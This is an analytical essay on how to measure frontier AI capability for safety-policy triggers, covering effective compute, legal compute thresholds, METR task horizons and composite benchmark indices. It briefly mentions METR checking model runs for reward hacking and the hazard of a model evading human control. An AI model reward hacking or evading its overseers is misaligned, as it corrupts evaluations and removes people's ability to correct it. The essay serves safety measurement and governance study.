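A developer can make a considerably better estimate for its own models because it knows exactly how it trained them and can run the old and new methods on the same data. Outside researchers have to compare published results from models that differ in many ways. The wide public interval therefore shows how little an outsider could do to check a company's internal estimate, but it doesn't measure the error in that estimate.

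Even careful internal comparisons can be wrong if a new method's benefit depends on scale. Developers often test a method on small models and assume that it will save the same fraction of compute on large ones. That is true only if the old and new scaling curves have the same α. Suppose a method doubles effective compute at 10²² operations, and this multiplier itself doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ operations the multiplier is 16, so a developer that relied on the small experiment would underestimate the large model's effective compute by a factor of eight.

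In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that small-scale experiments could explain only a small part of the efficiency gains that others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gains they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with scale, so on this view the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the model and on the older method chosen for comparison.

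Estimating effective compute directly from the large model's performance avoids the small-scale assumption, but after a few generations, nobody has trained a model with the old method at anything like the new scale. The developer then has to extend the old curve far beyond its data, where a small error in α causes a large error in the estimate. The developer can update the baseline more often, but then has to chain several comparisons, and their errors accumulate.

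### Gains that training compute misses

Developers now get much of their progress from work that pretraining compute does not capture, a more basic problem that better measurement would not solve.

Post-training is the broadest example. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Better prompts and scaffolds can add further gains without changing the model. Anthropic had no metric for these improvements and measured them all in calendar time, so six months of small refinements counted the same as six months that included a breakthrough.

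Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Many models can now work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. A user who pays for more computation can get more capability from the same trained model, so one figure for training compute corresponds to a range of abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the company's ability to release better models more often, with less training than earlier improvements had required, to advances in reasoning.

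In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can inherit much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the training compute. Counting only the operations used to train the small model would leave out most of the compute that made it capable. Effective compute measured by performance would be a better measure, provided the chosen tasks reflected what the small model had learned. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled from one below its High capability threshold, but applies its framework if the new model shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

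### What replaced the intervals

OpenAI dropped the 2× interval in its 2025 framework. The company now applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to major changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision said the company intended to test its most powerful models regularly, but did not tie the tests to a set increase in effective compute.

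Anthropic kept its 4× interval longer, as one way to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing, but removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it finds that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

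Effective compute remains in Anthropic's policy only as part of an example. To help explain what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean, Anthropic multiplies a 3× increase in compute by a 3× gain in efficiency to get a 9× "effective scaleup".

The new rules suit the way companies now work, because a developer that tests every major release has little need for a formula to decide when to test. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company met a calendar deadline. The rules work less well for models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases. Staff must judge whether such a model is "significantly more capable", because the rules give no numerical threshold. The 4× rule did set one in advance, although outsiders could not verify the company's calculation.

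### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use raw training compute, without adjusting for better algorithms. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's threshold is ten times higher, or about 19 months of growth in frontier training compute at Anthropic's estimate of 4.2× a year. Both laws count fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so they include some of the training that Anthropic's measure left out. Neither counts the compute later used to run the model for users.

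The main advantage of raw compute over effective compute is that outsiders can check it. A developer that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can compare that total with records of chip use and electricity, without access to the model or the company's research. To check effective compute, the auditor would need the developer's scaling curves and would have to trust its choice of baseline and test data.

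A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, however. If algorithms improve by 2.8× a year, a developer can match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with only 10²⁵ operations about 27 months later. Epoch's interval for the rate of improvement gives a range of 15 months to four years. A developer can partly avoid this uncertainty by studying its own models, but it is a serious problem for a legislator, who has to choose a number that will apply to everyone for years. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold also covers an increasing number of ordinary models.

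Both trends strengthen the Frontier Model Forum's objection to compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as a first filter still holds up reasonably well, partly because they exempt most small developers. Providers can contest the EU's presumption that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but no similar process corrects the omission of a dangerous model below it unless regulators look for one.

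In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separated these legal duties from their own safety policies. Anthropic said it would use separate compliance frameworks to address the specific thresholds in laws such as Senate Bill 53. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice.

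## Task-horizon length

Testers measure a task horizon on the finished model with its tools, so it includes the improvement from post-training, better scaffolds and longer reasoning. Effective compute, as developers defined it in their frameworks, left out much of that improvement. The task horizon's unit, hours of skilled human work, is also easy to explain. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how they time the humans.

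### How METR measures a horizon

METR developed the measure and still produces the best-known estimates. It starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. One task, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an engineer's review of the method.

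METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have about five years of experience on average. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours.

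The model attempts each task six times. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand using a separate, smaller set of tasks, and afterwards its reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope, β, is the amount by which the log of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is:

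h = 2^(α/β)

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and the log of its odds of success falls by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. At 80% success the log of the odds is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386. The task must be 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, about a fifth of the length, or 12 minutes. At 99% success the horizon is 18 seconds.

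Real models show similar gaps. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a slope of about 0.57.

A 50% horizon of two hours describes average success across two-hour tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with the mixed group.

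### Results from 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure in March. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon of any model had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the US government the same month, METR extrapolated that the trend would reach month-long tasks within five years.

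In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for the same models, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
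| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the changes come from the different tasks and from random variation between runs. All except GPT-4's are within the old intervals, but they would still matter to a developer with a fixed trigger. If the trigger had been three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the original suite and above it on version 1.1, without any change to the model.

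The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown has not happened yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

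METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that the chart ended at 16 hours. So from May to November, a developer with a trigger at 20 or 40 hours would have had no reliable public measurement to compare it with. At the November pace, horizons more than triple in that time.

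Other indicators were a poor substitute for measuring task horizons directly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's composite index to infer a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview in April. Seven months later, METR's highest figure for public models was less than a third of that. The task suites differ and METR's figure could be too low, but the conversion from index to horizon was probably far off.

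### Noise and what it means in months

A doubling time turns an error in the horizon into an error in calendar time:

months = 3.6 × log₂(higher estimate / lower estimate)

A fourfold range is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current pace. The interval for Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 is slightly wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 13 months of progress.

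The intervals grew mainly because there were too few long tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails as well as tasks on which it succeeds. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Once a model succeeds on most of the suite, its estimated horizon depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The results had therefore become sensitive to errors in the fitting procedure, one of which METR corrected in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

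Even experienced forecasters can read too much into such estimates. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

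The human completion times are another source of error. METR counts only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors start without background on the task, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

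People also differ in speed. If the contractors were consistently fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The next table converts these errors to months using the November doubling time.

| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 correction to the fitting | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.2 months |
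| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 months |
| New task suite, for GPT-5 | 55% higher | 2.3 months |
| Consistently fast or slow contractors | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 months either way |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.5 | 4.3-fold range | 7.6 months end to end |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.6 | 12.5-fold range | 13 months end to end |

An error that affects all horizons equally is less serious than the table suggests, because it cancels out if a developer uses the same task suite to decide which horizon is hazardous and to measure its models. It doesn't cancel out if the developer picks a horizon for its everyday meaning, such as 40 hours because that is a working week.

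METR's intervals also overstate how much results would vary if a developer repeated the test on the same tasks, because they reflect the variation expected with a fresh set of tasks. The wide intervals are therefore more of a problem for measuring software ability in general than for comparing this year's model with last year's on a fixed suite.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. When ErnestScribbler handled the human completion times in different ways, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters more, since METR's January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about 20%. ErnestScribbler could not test for one other bias without more data from METR. If METR timed faster people on the harder tasks, it has underestimated how long those tasks are, and horizons have been growing faster than it reports.

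Another problem is that doublings at different lengths may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the log of human time with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models, which predicted held-out results better. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

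Any sensible trigger today would be well above the flat region. But with so few long tasks, nobody can rule out another flat region at 50 or 200 hours. If one exists, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons several-fold, and a developer relying on the usual doubling time would have much less warning than planned.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve unwritten background knowledge, other people, and goals that are hard to score. In its original study, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure, points out that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic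 scoring.

METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

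Tests on ordinary work have also been disappointing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff and that none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite.

The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the gap between METR's time horizons and those on real work. According to Faisal's summary, he put the real-work 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. Naam's estimates may be too low, since employees may give models the work they find hardest. Even if they are too low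 by a factor of four, the gap is still about eightfold.

A developer could compensate for a large but constant gap by setting the trigger's threshold lower or higher, but there is good reason to expect the gap to change. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so a developer that relies on it more heavily could lengthen a model's horizon on tidy tasks without improving the model's judgement as much. Two models with the same horizon could then differ in how well they conduct research, which would violate Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints.

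### Autonomy or software skill

Supporters of the measure can argue that long tasks test autonomy directly. METR uses tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. To finish it, a model has to keep track of the goal, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Those abilities are a large part of the concern about autonomous systems. METR told the US government in 2025 that systems able to act independently for long periods could cause large-scale harm if they pursued destructive goals.

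The main weakness of this argument is that a task may be long for a person but short for a model. METR stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An engineer might spend most of an eight-hour task learning an unfamiliar software library that the model already knows. Passing that task would be evidence of knowledge and coding skill, but only weak evidence that the model can stick to a plan.

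Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows that human time predicts difficulty fairly well on METR's tasks, but it would do so under either explanation. A better test would compare tasks that take people equally long but need very different numbers of dependent steps. If models did much worse on the tasks with more steps, the horizon would be measuring something close to autonomy.

How well a time horizon measured on software tasks indicates danger depends on the hazard. Software skill is a large part of the danger that AI will automate AI research, and a suite of programming and machine-learning tasks is a reasonable sample of that work, though it doesn't test the judgement needed to choose a good research direction. The suite is much less representative of what a model would need to do to evade human control, because such a model would have to deal with people trying to stop it. METR expects horizons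 to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software can't simply be applied to other hazards.

On balance, task-horizon length is good enough to be a leading indicator for automated AI research, but it would be a poor sole trigger for safeguards against loss of control.

### Writing a horizon trigger

Few proposals have tied safeguards to a specific horizon. METR's 2025 submission asked the US government to develop formal standards for measuring long-horizon autonomy and to consider requiring better security above some threshold of capability, but it did not suggest a number of hours. Anthropic came closer in its October 2024 policy, which included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.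 As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's current threshold for automated research depends on the pace of AI progress. It does not include a task horizon.

A binding rule would need more detail. For example, a developer could promise to strengthen its security within 90 days after a named outside tester estimates that any of its models, including internal ones, has an 80% horizon above four hours on a named version of a task suite. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of four hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 20 hours.

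The success rate used to measure the horizon should depend on the hazard. An 80% horizon is closer to what someone needs before leaving a model unattended. METR avoids going much higher because a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. But a research team that can recognise a good result and discard the rest might benefit from a model that succeeds one time in ten. In the earlier 60-minute example, the 10% horizon is nearly 13 hours.

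The rule also has to specify which part of the confidence interval counts. If the trigger were a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it in February 2026 based on the upper end of the interval, but no public model had crossed it by November based on the central estimate. The choice would move the deadline by at least nine months.

Changes to the task suite are harder to handle. Testers have to replace tasks as models master them, and horizons measured on the old version don't convert to the new one at a fixed rate. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while GPT-4's fell by more than half. Testers should run the most recent models on both versions and publish a revised trigger before anyone measures the next model.

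The developer would also need an agreement with the tester. METR does not promise to test every model, and in August 2026 it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It publishes estimates only for public models, so its chart cannot show whether an internal model has crossed a threshold. Developers can give METR access before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A developer could run the tests itself, but outsiders would have to trust its scaffold and its decisions about which runs to exclude.

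The formula for placing a trigger, given earlier for a composite index, also works for horizons if the calculation uses doublings instead of points. Suppose experts expect a hazard at a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The safeguards take six months to build, which is 1.67 doublings at the current pace. Opus 4.5's confidence interval implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. For a 95% chance of being ready in time, the developer needs a further margin:

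1.645 × √(1² + 0.54²) = 1.87 doublings

If a developer expects the hazard at a task horizon of 160 hours, a number invented for illustration, the trigger should be 3.5 doublings lower, at about 14 hours. That figure uses Opus 4.5's measurement interval. Opus 4.6's wider interval would lower the trigger to about 11 hours, and with no measurement error it would be 16 hours. Public models have already passed all three figures. If the developer instead expected the hazard at 1,000 hours, the trigger would be about 86 hours with Opus 4.5's interval.

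## Composite capability indices

A composite capability index draws on many benchmarks, so it covers a wider range of abilities than a task horizon, which depends on a few hundred tasks that are mostly about software. Its makers can also add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. But its score has no natural unit. An index score of 155 means nothing to someone who doesn't know how other models scored, whereas most people can picture a task that takes 27 hours.

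### Why single benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because each covers only a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives examples of one benchmark that is too hard to distinguish between two models and one that is too easy. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Some benchmarks also contain many faulty questions, so the highest achievable score is below 100% and the last few points may be mostly noise.

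A developer could set a trigger at 80% on one benchmark, but the trigger would work only once. The next trigger would need a harder benchmark, and someone would have to decide what score on it represents more ability than 80% on the old one.

### Weighted averages

The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a well-known one. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, which combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. Coding's 25% is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), which asks for changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), a set of tasks that models do through a computer's command line.

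Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its index under the same conditions for every model, and anyone with the test scores can recompute the index score. Both are advantages when a company has to follow a rule based on the index. But a model's index score can change when the tests do. If Artificial Analysis replaces a test weighted at 15% with a harder one of the same weight, and a model that scored 90% on the old test scores 30% on the new one, its index score falls by nine points (0.15 × 60), although the model is no worse.

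Such changes are common. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The company has revised the index eight times since, including four times in September, and none of the nine current tests was in the January version in the same form. Changes in grading can also affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores in August after it upgraded the AI models that grade the answers and updated one of the tests.

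A trigger set at 60 on this index would therefore have meant something different in January than in November. The same problem affects long-term trends. The public dashboard Globaia stopped using the index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now publishes a second measure based on item response theory, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart. The company's *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the weighted average to rank the leading models.

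### One scale for models and benchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. It estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so a student doesn't lose out by taking a harder paper. Ho and colleagues use nearly the same model for AI, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

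Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index that Epoch built with this method.

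| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The curve flattens near 100%, so a saturated benchmark gives testers little information. On ARC-AGI, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points near 50%, but about two between 97% and 98%, where a single faulty question can therefore shift the ECI estimate ten times as much.

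Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

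Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best models in the paper improved by 0.55 units a year, which converts to between 13 and 16 ECI points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the conversion.

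### Two models with one benchmark in common

Suppose an older model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a newer model has taken the medium benchmark and a hard one. Results from many other models show that the medium benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and that all three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. With that slope, a score of 73% means a model's capability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% means it is 10 points below.

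| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | Not taken (predicted 5%) |
| Newer model | Not taken (predicted 95%) | 73% | 27% |

The medium benchmark puts the older model at 130 and the newer one at 150. The easy benchmark must then have a difficulty of 120, because the older model is 10 points above it, and the hard one must have a difficulty of 160. The equation now gives the missing scores, and it can also place a third model that has taken only the hard benchmark. If that model scores 50%, its capability is 160, which is 30 points above the older model, even though the two have never taken the same test.

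Everything in this example depends on the medium benchmark. If a better scaffold had raised the newer model's score there from 73% to 78%, its estimated capability would be almost three points higher. The estimates for the hard benchmark's difficulty and the third model's capability would rise by the same amount, even though the third model's own result hasn't changed. An error in the medium benchmark's slope would be worse. If the slope were really 0.2, the gap between the first two models would be 10 points instead of 20. Such errors do less damage when models share more benchmarks, because no single benchmark then determines the answer.

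### How well the method performs

In the paper, the predictions explain an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures probably overstate how well the method would predict new scores, because the same scores were used to fit it. The paper's rankings also match most users' impressions, with GPT-5 above o3, for example, but this is less informative because any sensible index would do the same.

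Ho and colleagues also tested the index against METR's task horizons. They used about 60% of the models to find a formula linking the two measures, then predicted the horizons of the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The predictions had an R² of 0.85. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median R² was 0.62. For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, between METR's two published estimates.

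The formula has also held up fairly well since. If the best models had kept improving by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's score, they would have reached about 3.36 in November 2026, which corresponds to 41 hours. METR's highest figure for public models that month was 27 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The difference is about two months of progress at the current pace.

A third application, estimating algorithmic progress, was less successful. Ho and colleagues related capability, C, to training compute with the equation C = k × ln F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But k varied so much between three families of Meta's Llama models that the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.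 The index therefore has not resolved the uncertainty about algorithmic progress that also affects estimates of effective compute.

### Detecting an acceleration

An index that rises steadily could reveal when AI progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores over time, fitting the point where the lines meet as well, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the ratio exceeded a set value, they counted it as an acceleration.

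The method detected the change within two or three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real doubling began in one period out of ten and the method always caught it, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The method would be reasonable for deciding when to investigate further, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but poor for triggering safeguards directly.

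In the real data, the method finds that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so applying the threshold strictly would have missed the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 90% acceleration that month, but finds only a 40% acceleration in METR's task horizons, in October 2024. Two straight lines also describe a gradual change poorly, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language summary of Ho and colleagues' paper, acknowledges that real accelerations may be gradual.

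### What limits the number

An index is least precise for the most capable models, which are the ones a trigger has to measure. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain. Very hard new benchmarks don't help much at first, because while nearly every model scores close to zero, there is little data for estimating how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval covers five or six months of progress.

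The missing scores are a problem because developers choose which results to publish and may choose the flattering ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch limits this bias by running its own tests and by including independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. However, scores from outside sources often come from different scaffolds, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how they were tested.

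AI data also differ from the exam results for which statisticians designed IRT. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities were clustered or skewed. The ECI avoids the size problem by using dozens of benchmark averages instead of thousands of individual questions, but it still faces clustering because many of the AI models it compares are closely related.

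The choice of benchmarks affects the result because no single number describes every skill. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would predict, and worse on mathematics. An index with more coding tests would therefore give them higher scores. The method also gives extra weight to subjects with many benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

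Specialised models are a bigger concern for safety. Epoch AI warns that they may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, so a trigger based on the general index could miss a dangerous biology model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this with versions of the index that keep the general estimates of benchmark difficulty and slope but calculate each model's capability only from benchmarks in one field. A cybersecurity version adds tests from outside the general index.

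Past scores can also change. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. These shifts are usually small, but a binding rule needs to specify what happens if a model's score crosses the trigger in March and a new fit puts it back below the trigger in May.

Finally, a score means something only in comparison with other scores. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data nearly as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Even if the steps are equal in this sense, a ten-point rise could make almost no difference to an attacker in one part of the scale and remove the last obstacle in another.

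### How Anthropic builds its own index

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use and calls the result the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic fits all the data together and treats different settings of the same model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130, as in Epoch's index.

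The private benchmarks are an improvement in some ways, because outsiders can't train on tests they have never seen and Anthropic can write hard ones as soon as it needs them. But other companies' models haven't been tested on them, and only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, as the medium benchmark did in the earlier example. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. An AECI of 160 and an ECI of 160 could represent quite different levels of ability, even though both scales give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same score.

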